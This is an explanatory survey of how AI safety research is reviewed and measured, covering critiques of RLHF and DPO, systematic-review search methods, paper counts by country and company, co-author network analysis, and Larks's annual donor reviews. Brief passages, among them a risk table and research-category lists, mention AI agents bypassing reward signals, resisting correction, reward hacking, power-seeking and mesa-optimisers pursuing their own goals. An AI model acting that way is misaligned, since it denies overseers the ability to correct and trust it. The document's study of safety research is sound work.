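Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the score-based form of post-training to which game-theoretic methods offer an alternative. The scores come from a reward model, which developers fit to people's choices between pairs of answers. They usually assume that

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the score of an answer to prompt x, and σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability.

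In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) look for what can go wrong at each stage of RLHF. They call a problem tractable if developers could plausibly solve it with better RLHF, and fundamental if they would have to avoid it or compensate for it by other means. For example, the mistakes evaluators make because they are rushed are a tractable problem, while their inability to judge a difficult task even when they take care is a fundamental one.

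Casper and colleagues admit that the boundary between tractable and fundamental problems is soft. If a company gives its evaluators an AI assistant that points out errors in long answers, one could describe this as better feedback within RLHF or as an addition to it, and whether the problem it addresses counts as "fundamental" may depend on that description. A problem can also be fundamental to one method but not to another. Casper and colleagues regard it as fundamental that a single reward function can't represent a diverse society, but the game-theoretic methods surveyed by Cai and colleagues avoid one form of this problem, circular majority preferences, by not using scores.

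*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann and three colleagues, 2023) focuses more on how the method works and where people can apply it. It connects RLHF to earlier research on learning from preferences, and includes robots and simulated control tasks as well as language models. It covers the types of feedback people can give, which questions to ask them, how to train the reward model, and how to train a system with it. The survey is probably more useful than Casper and colleagues' review for someone building an RLHF system, but the Casper review is a better starting point for deciding how far to trust one.

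Many developers have since adopted direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Standard RLHF looks for a model π that earns a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, π_ref. If β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away, the best solution satisfies

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

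The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two answers' scores. Developers can substitute the remaining expression into the formula for preferences and train π directly on the comparisons.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the method's many variants by data, learning framework, constraints on the model, and properties of the model. It also compares variants on standard benchmarks, which is valuable because researchers who propose a variant usually choose their own test conditions.

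DPO removes some of the practical difficulties that Casper and colleagues describe, such as the instability of reinforcement learning. But the derivation above shows that the language model still contains an implicit reward function. DPO also learns from the same human judgements, so it inherits their errors.

### Builders and critics

Lee Sharkey led the review that listed eight limitations of sparse autoencoders, even though he was one of the first people to propose using them to decompose language models. Bereska and Gavves had less of a stake in the method but were more enthusiastic about it.

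Researchers who develop a method are well placed to explain its failures because they have often run the experiments. But the remedies they propose tend to continue the same line of research. Sharkey and colleagues respond to the limitations of sparse dictionary learning by calling for better training methods, firmer theory and networks that are easier to decompose. These suggestions are reasonable, but they all assume that decomposing networks is worth the effort.

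Critics more often say what a method must achieve to justify that effort. Räuker and colleagues wanted interpretability tools to help engineers do useful things, and encouraged comparisons with simple methods. The DeepMind team's test met both criteria, and its results counted against a method that had barely existed for language models when the survey appeared. A general standard like this can stay useful longer than a judgment of one technique.

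However, critics also have their own methods to promote. Räuker and colleagues suggest that synthesising adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail, may be an especially general way to find new flaws. Casper led two of the papers they cite for this. The critics of RLHF also include people who helped develop learning from preferences, such as Dorsa Sadigh and Erdem Bıyık, who had used it to teach robots.

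The same person can also sound more or less critical depending on the document. Neel Nanda co-wrote both the January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues and DeepMind's progress update two months later. The review called sparse dictionary learning a leading method with substantial limitations, while the update speculated that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders. New results explain part of the difference, but the review also combined many people's opinions and said it did not necessarily reflect any one author's views.

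## Systematic reviews and what their search rules miss

Systematic reviewers publish their rules for finding and selecting papers, so readers can check choices that a narrative review leaves unexplained. Reviewers still rely on judgement, much of it in early choices such as which databases and search terms to use.

### The steps of the method

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh followed all the usual steps of a systematic review, starting with two research questions. They asked what types of risk AI safety research addresses, at any stage from designing a system to decommissioning it, and what researchers have proposed to reduce those risks.

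Next, reviewers choose databases and write a search string, the combination of words that a record must contain. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched titles, abstracts and authors' keywords in Web of Science and Scopus. They used an asterisk to allow any ending, so that "align*" would match both "aligned" and "alignment". Such a term can also match irrelevant papers, such as genetics papers about aligning sequences. So McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, excluded records that mentioned genomes or protein sequences. A string can also miss relevant papers, such as one on reward hacking whose title, abstract and keywords contain none of the required safety terms.

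The reviewers' search returned 2,666 papers after they removed duplicates. This is surprisingly few, because the published search string accepts any paper that mentions machine learning and contains both a word beginning with "robust" and a word beginning with "model", as a great many machine learning papers do. The reviewers may have applied another limit without reporting it, so someone who repeated the search could get a very different number.

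Reviewers often supplement a search by snowballing, which means following citations from papers they already have, either back to earlier works or forward to later ones. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh snowballed from 11 influential papers, partly to pick up important preprints, and found another 117. The results depend on the starting papers, which here included a survey of machine unlearning, or making a model forget some of its training data. Starting from papers on agent foundations would probably have led to a different set.

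Then they screened the 2,783 candidates, first by title and abstract and then by full text, and kept about 14%. They excluded papers that did not state a need for safe AI, papers that were not mainly about AI, and papers too specific to one application to offer a broader lesson.

Finally, reviewers code the papers by labelling them and grouping the labels into categories. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh added their own keywords to those each paper's authors had supplied, and refined the list as they read. They acknowledge that this introduces some bias but believe it matters little because they coded so many papers. Coding many papers tends to cancel out random mistakes, but it doesn't reduce a consistent bias, such as always putting a certain kind of paper in the wrong category.

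### What *AI Safety for Everyone* found

The review sorts the 383 papers into eight types of risk, adapted from an earlier list by DeepMind. The table shows them from most to least common.

| Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A classifier learns from wrongly labelled data |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell how a model reaches its decisions |
| System misspecification | Developers misjudge what a system needs to do |
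| Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals don't match people's preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | An agent breaks a safety constraint while learning |
| Adversarial attacks | An attacker poisons the training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | An agent bypasses its reward signal or resists correction |

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the largest group of papers developed and tested practical algorithms, such as classifiers that tolerate noise. Many others used simulations to train safer agents. About 10% presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments. Few researchers had tested physical robots.

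Papers that directly discuss existential risk fall under undesirable behaviour, the smallest category. Kasirzadeh (2025) wrote in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, a summary for the website Tech Policy Press, that only "a very small fraction" of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction risk, while about two-thirds proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce risks.

The two researchers use these findings to argue against equating AI safety with existential risk, though neither wants work on existential risk to stop. They think this equation can exclude people who approach safety in other ways, mislead the public, and provoke resistance to safety measures among people who doubt predictions of existential risk. They would rather treat AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Kasirzadeh suggests, for example, that AI developers could report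 incidents to a confidential database like the one aviation has for near misses.

### Does the search support the argument?

The review is easily strong enough to refute the claim that AI safety research deals only with existential risk. A few dozen counterexamples would be enough, no matter how many forum posts the search missed.

A claim about proportions is harder to support, because the proportion of the sample that discusses existential risk reflects the whole field only if the sample is representative. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search excluded the forums and laboratory blogs where people worried about existential risk often publish, and its use of the search term "robust" favoured papers about ordinary reliability. Both choices probably lowered the proportion.

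The coding may have lowered it further. Someone might study interpretability because they fear losing control of a superintelligent system, but write a conference paper that never mentions this fear. A reviewer would reasonably file the paper under lack of monitoring. So a count of papers that explicitly discuss existential risk would underestimate how many researchers care about it, even within the peer-reviewed literature. But many forum posts describe practical experiments on current models, and nobody can say how much including the posts would change the proportions without coding them.

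Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concede much of this, writing that a comprehensive analysis would include a detailed study of the forums and calling their own overview valuable but not exhaustive. Kasirzadeh's later summary is less careful. It doesn't mention the forums, and it describes all 383 papers as peer-reviewed, although the review itself qualifies this with "primarily" and used snowballing partly to bring in preprints.

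In their 2026 follow-up, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh filled part of the gap. They added 1,397 papers from individual researchers and from 35 laboratories and other organisations, including Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. These papers made up nearly four-fifths of their AI safety collection. They still left out blog posts, because these usually lack useful metadata.

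In the follow-up, system misspecification replaced noise and outliers as the most common type of risk. The follow-up also describes AI safety as mainly anticipating risks from AI capabilities, which is somewhat closer to the picture that *AI Safety for Everyone* had tried to correct. The wider choice of sources may be only one reason for the change. The new papers are also more recent, and the coding was different. One person labelled each paper from its title and abstract alone, with up to three categories. The annotations are public, so someone could compare the original 383 papers with the additions under the same coding rules.

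Even among peer-reviewed papers, the original review covers only part of what now exists. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a forum post, reports that a language model read all 55,794 papers accepted at three large machine learning conferences since 2019 and classified 2,328 as AI safety papers. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, so most of the safety papers probably appeared after Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search in November 2023.

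### Three other designs

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) reviewed existing classifications of AI risks rather than research on reducing them. They registered their protocol publicly in April 2024, so readers can see which two exclusion rules they added later.

They searched Scopus and seven preprint servers. With records from snowballing and experts, they had 17,288, too many to read one by one. So they used active learning, in which software predicts which records are relevant and puts those first. Two reviewers each labelled a random sample to train the software, which then updated its predictions as they worked through the queue. They screened 7,945 records and excluded the other 9,343 unread.

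With this method, it is hard to know when to stop. Slattery and colleagues set four conditions for stopping, including that the last 50 records had contained nothing relevant and that the software had already shown them four papers they knew to be important. They met every condition except the one about known papers, because one of the four was still several thousand places down the queue. When they switched to another prediction model, that paper appeared within the first two records. If they hadn't checked for known papers, they would have stopped too early without knowing it.

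Stopping rules of this kind are meant to find 95% of the relevant records in the queue, but they don't cover documents that never entered it. The database search included preprints as well as journals, yet it found only 21 of the 43 documents in the first version of the repository. Another 13 came from snowballing and nine from expert suggestions.

Further recommendations have since brought the total to 74 documents, which list 1,725 risks. Most of the later additions were probably too new for the original search, but some were not. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), a discussion paper that the UK government wrote for its 2023 AI Safety Summit entered the repository only in December 2025.

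McKinlay and colleagues wanted a more precise definition of value alignment, roughly the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values. They included papers that both tried to define the problem and discussed how hard it is to solve. After a first search of Scopus, they noticed that virtue ethics and the social contract were relevant, so they ran a second search for those topics. A third search covered multi-agent systems. Screening left 128 papers, and the bibliographies of those papers supplied another 44. One person coded the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172, and the full text of 85.

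McKinlay and colleagues report that their searches returned 734 papers, but the figures they give for the three searches (535, 138 and 53) add up to 726. The discrepancy is too small to affect their conclusions. One advantage of a systematic review is that readers can check counts like these.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* is systematic in another sense. Its 29 authors reviewed the literature on each of five stages of risk management, from planning to mitigation. They asked whether each open problem arose because experts disagreed about the science, because safety practices for the newest AI systems conflicted with established risk management, or because organisations failed to apply what experts already agreed on.

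This structure makes it harder to overlook an entire stage. But the introduction, which explains the approach, gives no databases or search terms, so a reader couldn't repeat the search. The authors describe their list as illustrative and warn against drawing conclusions from its gaps. They may list few problems in an area because researchers don't yet understand it well enough to say what the problems are.

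### Estimating what a search missed

Reviewers can sometimes estimate how many papers they have missed by comparing two searches. Suppose one search finds 300 relevant papers, a second finds 200, and 120 papers appear in both. The first search found 120 of the second's 200 papers, or 60%. If the searches are independent, meaning that a paper found by one is no more or less likely to be found by the other, the first search should also have found about 60% of all relevant papers. Since it found 300, the total is about 500. The two searches together found 380 different papers, so they missed about 120.

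In general, if the searches find n₁ and n₂ papers and share m, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m = (300 × 200) / 120 = 500.

The two searches found 300 + 200 − 120 = 380 different papers, so they missed about 120. (This equals the overlap only by coincidence.) Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

The estimate is very sensitive to the overlap between the searches. If they had shared 150 papers, the estimate would have been 400, and if only 60, 1,000. Searches that tend to find the same papers therefore make the literature look smaller than it is.

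The searches by McKinlay and colleagues show how wrong this estimate can be. Their first and third searches used the same terms for value alignment. The first also accepted the word "agent", while the third required "multi agent system" or "agent based", so every record in the third should also have been in the first, except any that Scopus added in the three months between them. If all 53 records were in both, the formula would give (535 × 53) / 53 = 535, which would mean that the first search had missed nothing, but the reviewers found 44 more papers in bibliographies. They designed the second search to find papers on topics that the first had not covered, so using it instead would probably give a small overlap and an estimate that was far too high.

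A keyword search and a list of experts' suggestions would make a better pair, because they find papers in different ways. Famous papers are easy to find with either method, so the two still wouldn't be fully independent, and it is usually safer to treat the result as a minimum.

The estimate also covers only the kinds of document that the searches could have found. If there were another 1,000 relevant forum posts and neither search covered forums, the two searches would still find 300 and 200 papers, with 120 in common. The estimate would still be 500, but the true total would be 1,500.

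### Narrative reviews, systematic reviews and grey literature

Systematic reviews are better than narrative ones for finding out how common something is. Slattery and colleagues found that only 3% of the risk frameworks they examined covered the welfare of AI systems, and that a typical framework covered eight of the review's 24 categories of risk. A narrative reviewer might notice that people seldom mention AI welfare, but couldn't put a number on it without a defined set of documents to count. McKinlay and colleagues found that researchers usually invented their own test scenarios or reused their own earlier ones, which makes methods of value alignment difficult to compare. This pattern is easier to see after reading many papers with the same questions in mind.

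Narrative reviews are better than systematic ones for judging whether an argument is sound, because counting papers gives a decisive experiment and a weak one the same weight. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh picked representative papers for each type of risk by citation count, which reflects a paper's influence more than its correctness. Narrative reviewers can examine an important result closely, as Anwar and colleagues did with the theorem about prompts, and can add a paper that appeared last week.

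A review can also combine the two approaches, sometimes without much planning. McKinlay and colleagues ran their main searches in November 2023 and published in March 2026, after what they call "an explosion of interest" in aligning language models. They discuss some of this later work and conclude that it fits their analysis. But they don't describe a search for it, so this part of their paper is in effect a short narrative review and deserves less weight than the rest.

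A protocol can include grey literature, and more than half of the 74 documents in the AI Risk Repository are preprints or reports. Forum posts are harder to include because they often have no abstract or keywords, their authors can edit them, and the same result may appear both as a post and as a paper. Reviewers could name the forums in advance, save a dated copy, screen every post from a fixed period and match posts to later papers. Some posts are already collected in a public dataset of alignment research. The database *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* at first left out forum posts, but its compiler has been working on adding them from that dataset.

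Including posts would also help reviewers tell whether research has declined or only changed format. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* reports an unexpected drop in technical safety papers in 2020 that it could not explain. With posts in the same database, reviewers could have checked whether posts increased as papers declined.

McKinlay and colleagues left out non-academic platforms because writing there may get less scrutiny than academic work. Reviewers who share this concern could still include posts from these platforms and report the results for them separately. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, this would show whether the small share of papers on existential risk reflects the whole field or mainly the work published in journals and conferences.

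## Counting papers and mapping who works with whom

Systematic reviewers read at least the abstract of every paper they include, while bibliometric researchers leave most of the reading to software so they can cover tens of thousands of papers. Bibliometric researchers mainly count papers that match a keyword or that a classifier labels as safety research, group papers with similar text, and draw networks of co-authors or of citations between papers.

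### Counts by topic and country

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) made an early count of papers on 11 topics, including reward hacking, value alignment and AI policy. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019, adjusting the searches until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. They found that research had grown a great deal since 2015, and that work on interpretability and explanation had contributed most.

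The 90% figure measures precision, the share of a search's results that are relevant. It doesn't measure recall, the share of all relevant papers that the search finds, so a search with 90% precision could still miss most of the literature. Juric and colleagues also left out verifiability because they couldn't write a clean search for it. Their most frequent keywords included "fuzzy systems" and "genetic algorithms", which suggests that the searches brought in a lot of general machine learning. Paper counts can't show which topic is most important in the long term. Juric and colleagues argue that it is value alignment, because a system that shares people's goals has no reason to harm them.

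The largest counts come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety*, staff first labelled a set of articles by hand. They then generated rougher labels with keywords and other simple rules, trained a classifier on them, and ran it over English-language articles on AI. ETO defines safety research broadly, as work to ensure that AI systems do their intended job with minimal adverse side effects in real-world conditions. The definition includes research on bias and explainability.

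The figures below, from ETO's *AI safety* page, cover 2019 to 2024. American articles make up 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The last column, calculated from ETO's figures, shows the share of each country's articles that were among the most-cited 10% for their year.

| Country | Articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Share in top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
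| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 13.0 | 4.3% |

American and Chinese articles are cited almost equally when ETO compares articles only with others from the same year. Without that adjustment, American articles average far more citations, but China's output has grown faster, so its articles are newer on average and have had less time to collect them. Both comparisons measure attention, not quality. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the data also omit articles without an English title or abstract, which makes the figures for China especially uncertain.

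Comparing one edition of these counts with another is risky. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, of which 30%, or roughly 13,500, had at least one American author. The newer edition drops 2018 and adds 2024. Since annual American output rose by 66% between 2019 and 2024, the American total should have gone up, but it is about 1,700 lower. The likely reason is a change in the data. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate information about authors' affiliations and an expanded classification of research fields. The drop in the American share from 30% to 21% is therefore poor evidence that the United States is losing ground.

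Two recent counts use narrower definitions and find steeper growth. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and reports that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives 0.7% and 6.1% for the same years at three of those conferences. The close agreement is reassuring, but both relied on language models reading titles and abstracts, so they could share the same errors.

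If safety becomes a popular topic, researchers may start to describe work they would have done anyway as safety research, and any count that classifies papers by their abstracts will record this as growth. In the forum post's data, 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The share may have fallen because newcomers took up safety problems or because researchers relabelled existing work. Someone could test this by classifying old and new papers on their methods and experiments alone, with the statements of motivation removed.

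### Counts by company

Funders want to know what AI companies already work on, so that they can support something else. To help them, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorizes safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), searched the companies' websites, and searched arXiv for papers with certain terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They put each paper in the single category that fitted best.

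| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

The total of 80 corrects the study's first version, which had only 61 papers because faulty code had excluded relevant ones. IAPS's web page for the study still gives the old figure. An error of this size matters because several categories contain fewer than four papers.

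Because companies keep some research private, to protect a commercial advantage or to avoid helping attackers, Delaney and colleagues also asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They concluded that companies had little incentive to do more on model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design, and that these areas might progress slowly without outside money. They expected companies to have more reason to work on controlling untrusted AIs, even though they had found no papers in that category either. Considering incentives makes their analysis more useful than the counts alone, but the conclusions are judgements, and they call their predictions tentative.

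A later count also seems to have missed public research. For *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, Finke had a language model classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers by title, and found that safety's share of Anthropic's output was falling. A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the count apparently left out. The missing posts included work on a model organism, a category in which the IAPS count had found almost nothing. Another reader objected that companies publish little of their research on making language models more capable. If so, safety's share of publications could be much higher than its share of the research.

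More recent figures differ in scope, so they can't simply extend the IAPS count. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, up to March 2025. In the forum post's count for the three machine learning conferences, 107 safety papers had at least one Google DeepMind author, 74 had an OpenAI author and 51 had an Anthropic author. DeepMind's total falls to 42 if only papers led by its own researchers are counted. ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes Robert Bosch, an engineering firm, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The list reflects ETO's broad definition more than it reflects who leads research on advanced AI.

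### Grouping papers by their text

Clustering can reveal topics that nobody thought to search for. Software first turns each title and abstract into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that similar texts get similar lists. A common measure of the similarity of two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

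For *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and his colleagues embedded forum posts and arXiv papers with SPECTER, a language model made for scientific documents. They used a program called UMAP to compress the embeddings while keeping similar documents close together. Then they applied k-means, which places k centres among the documents and assigns each document to the nearest one, so as to minimise

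Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − c(i)‖²,

where zᵢ is the position of document i and c(i) is the centre assigned to it.

They named the five clusters agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. Agent alignment concerns systems that act in an environment, while tool alignment concerns systems such as language models that turn an input into an output. Now that developers routinely build agents out of language models, the same documents might divide differently.

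The formula can't determine how many clusters there should be, because adding a centre never increases the best achievable sum, and with one centre per document the sum is zero. Kirchner and his colleagues admit that their choice of five was partly subjective. Roytburg and Miller used ten for a similar picture of safety and ethics papers. Arb Research also tried automatic clustering for its 2025 review.

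Some programs set the number of clusters automatically, but the result still depends on the programs' settings. *Whose fairness?* (2026) applied one to 692 abstracts about AI bias and got four clusters with tuned UMAP settings and three with the default ones. The study used its own hand-made categories to help choose the tuned settings, so some of the agreement between the four clusters and those categories came from that choice. A cluster that appears under many different settings is better evidence of a real subfield than one that appears in a single map.

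### The co-author network in *Mind the Gap!*

Roytburg and Miller wanted to know whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They used co-authorship because it shows direct collaboration, whereas a citation may be only a passing mention or a criticism. By this measure, though, a safety researcher who learns a lot from ethics papers but never writes with ethics researchers looks completely isolated from them.

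Roytburg and Miller also used their keyword labels for papers to classify people. They labeled an author pure safety if the author's papers matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if they matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. In a test on papers from the surveys that had supplied the keywords, the filter missed 7 of 75 safety papers and 15 of 75 ethics papers. It probably missed a larger share of other papers, which may use less familiar vocabulary.

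Their main result, that 83.1% of links stayed inside one community, is a measure of homophily. It needs a baseline, because some links stay inside by chance. If a fraction p of researchers work on safety, the rest work on ethics, and everyone chooses co-authors at random, the expected homophily is

H₀ = p² + (1 − p)².

If researchers paired up at random, 0.25 + 0.25 = 50% of collaborations would be within the same group when the two groups are equal in size. If 80% of researchers work on safety, the figure is 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%. A homophily of 70% would therefore show considerable separation between equal groups but almost none in an 80/20 split.

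Roytburg and Miller report that their result was significantly above chance but don't give the chance value, which can be worked out from their other figures. They found that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stayed within their own group. So for every link between the groups there were about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics, which means 4.91 of every 5.91 links, or 83.1%, stayed within a group. Safety researchers account for about 55% of the ends of these links, so the share expected by chance is 0.55² + 0.45², or about 51%, far below the observed 83.1%.

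But this baseline is probably too low, because the authors' labels come from the same papers as the links. Suppose that each paper is independently equally likely to be on safety or ethics, and that each author writes three papers and is labelled by the majority topic. Two authors share one paper, which is on safety. Each is labelled a safety researcher unless both of their other papers are on ethics, so each has a 3/4 chance of getting that label. The probability that their labels match is (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5%, even though neither chose the other by field. Roytburg and Miller's tests shuffled the authors' labels or rewired the links, and both remove this effect from the baseline. A fairer test would shuffle topics among the papers and then relabel the authors.

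The labels raise another difficulty. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 27% were pure safety, 22% pure ethics and 51% mixed. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't share a paper, because it would have to be both pure safety and pure ethics. The links between the groups must therefore involve mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned these authors to one side, but they don't explain how. They also state that over four-fifths of collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or ethics, which is hard to reconcile with half the authors in the network having done both.

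Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people connect the safety and ethics communities. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and checked how many of these chains passed through the 5% of authors with the most co-authors. The abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but the results are about these authors.

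| Share of chains passing through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |

The top 5%'s share is barely higher than it is with shuffled labels. Well-connected authors would be part of most chains between almost any two groups in this network, so the result is little evidence about safety and ethics in particular. Roytburg and Miller call the connection extremely fragile because the top 1%'s share drops to zero once the 100 best-connected authors are removed, but it also drops to zero with shuffled labels.

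Their evidence on distance is also mixed. They found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels, which suggests some separation. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five steps, so by this measure ethics researchers are closer to safety researchers than to one another.

The papers' texts suggest that the fields may be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared embeddings of safety and ethics abstracts year by year and found them growing more similar, mainly because safety papers had moved towards ethics papers. This is compatible with a divided co-author network, since researchers can take up one another's topics without working together. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making scientific prose more uniform. Their sources also changed over time, since the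 most recent safety papers all come from the laboratories, organisations and individual researchers they added for the follow-up.

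## Annual lists of research agendas written by practitioners

People who work in or near AI safety have written long forum posts that list who is doing what and why. They try to explain what each team hopes to achieve and whether anyone expects it to succeed, which is hard to learn from paper counts. The longest series, by a forum user called Larks, evaluated organisations for donors. Later compilers mostly indexed research agendas instead of making such judgements.

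### Larks's reviews for donors

Every year from 2016 to 2021, Larks reviewed what AI safety organisations had produced. He likened this to GiveWell's evaluation of global health charities and to a securities analyst's work. In the 2021 review, he summarised papers from December 2020 to November 2021, often adding his opinion, and compared each organisation's output with its budget.

This gives an organisation's average cost-effectiveness, but an organisation can be cost-effective and still have no use for more money. So Larks also estimated how urgently each one needed donations, using

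reserves = (cash and grants) / (next year's budget).

The Center for the Governance of AI, which had just separated from Oxford University, had about $3.5 million and expected it to last two or three years. Larks was sceptical of charities that wanted reserves for much more than 18 months, so by his standard the center didn't need donations yet. He couldn't assess some other organisations this way, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which shared no financial information because the university had apparently banned it from fundraising.

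Output was harder to measure than money. Larks looked at papers and largely ignored outreach, partly because it is hard to know whom to credit for a rise in public interest. He could discuss only a sample of the papers from prolific groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, so their output looked smaller than it was. Judging groups by past work also favoured older ones, which Larks accepted because he thought people who knew a new organisation well should be the first to fund it. One reader doubted that anyone could quickly tell which papers were important, since it was hard to say even which work from 2012 had advanced the field.

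The 2021 review was so long that Larks advised against reading it from start to finish. He grouped papers by organisation and gave each paper one of 21 hashtags, such as #Interpretability or #GameTheory, so that readers could search the page by topic. He said he had chosen the hashtags unscientifically, and suggested searching for more than one because a paper might fit several.

Larks's comments on a paper by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda show what a well-informed reader can add. The paper describes a system that learns by imitating a teacher and asks for help when its plausible models of the teacher disagree. According to a forum post, the paper was meant to address mesa-optimisers, which are trained systems that pursue goals of their own. Larks noticed that the paper never used the term and wondered whether peer reviewers were the reason. A keyword search for "mesa-optimiser" would have found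 the post but not the paper.

Before publishing, Larks showed organisations drafts of the sections about them. He named 22 organisations, including funders, that had received drafts in 2021. The organisations were well placed to catch mistakes, but they also had an interest in a favourable account.

Larks had conflicts of interest too. He had once been strict about them, but by 2021 he had many, and another ethical obligation prevented him from disclosing them all individually. He told readers to assume he could have a conflict involving any organisation in the review, which gave them no way to tell which of his verdicts to discount.

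To rely less on his own judgement, Larks asked each organisation which other one it would most like to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supports individual researchers, among others, was the clear winner. Some organisations may have hoped for a grant from the fund, but Larks thought they could expect too small a share of any extra money for this to affect their answers much. He also warned that the question favoured well-known and well-connected organisations.

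Larks wrote his choice of where to donate in rot13 so that readers could reach their own conclusions before seeing it. This cipher replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so LTFF becomes YGSS, and applying it again restores the original. In 2021, he wrote that he was giving to the LTFF. Many of the groups he thought did the best research were companies or already had enough money, and others disclosed too little for him to evaluate them. He added that, because of his conflicts of interest, nobody should treat his choice as a recommendation.

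In August 2022, Larks (2022) announced in *Larks's Quick takes* that he would stop writing the reviews because they took a lot of time, he had too many conflicts of interest, and he no longer needed to write them to stay involved in the community. He also thought that he could do little for small donors now that large funders were spending so much. If a large funder already supported an organisation, it would probably give less whenever a small donor gave more. If large funders had rejected an organisation, a small donor who disagreed with them was probably wrong. If large funders had never heard of an organisation, Larks probably couldn't help either.

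Nuño Sempere replied that the review could still be valuable by changing the large funders' minds, and suggested that Larks get a research assistant, a role Larks had advertised in the 2021 review. Ozzie Gooen thought the reviews might be more useful than ever because people were making more decisions about the field, but said that Larks's time had also become more valuable.

### An overview with opinions

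*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, 2022) summarises the work of 24 organisations, academics and projects. Larsen and Lifland spent about 75 hours on it. Larsen wrote about 85% of the text, mostly while taking part in MATS, a mentoring programme for new researchers. They listed team sizes where they could, and at least one of them gave an opinion on each approach.

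They often stated the beliefs their opinions depended on. For example, researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI had proposed a system that is uncertain about what a person wants and therefore defers to that person. Larsen thought this might make sense for other kinds of AI, but he didn't see how to get a deep learning system to try to do what the person wants. He put the probability that deep learning would lead to AGI at about 95%, while Lifland put it at over 80%. A reader who thinks deep learning won't lead to AGI can therefore give their criticism less weight.

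Larsen and Lifland warned that none of the researchers had endorsed their summaries and that they knew little about academic work. They expected mistakes and hoped readers would correct them. They rewrote part of their account of the Center for AI Safety after one of its employees commented.

### What a Shallow review entry contains

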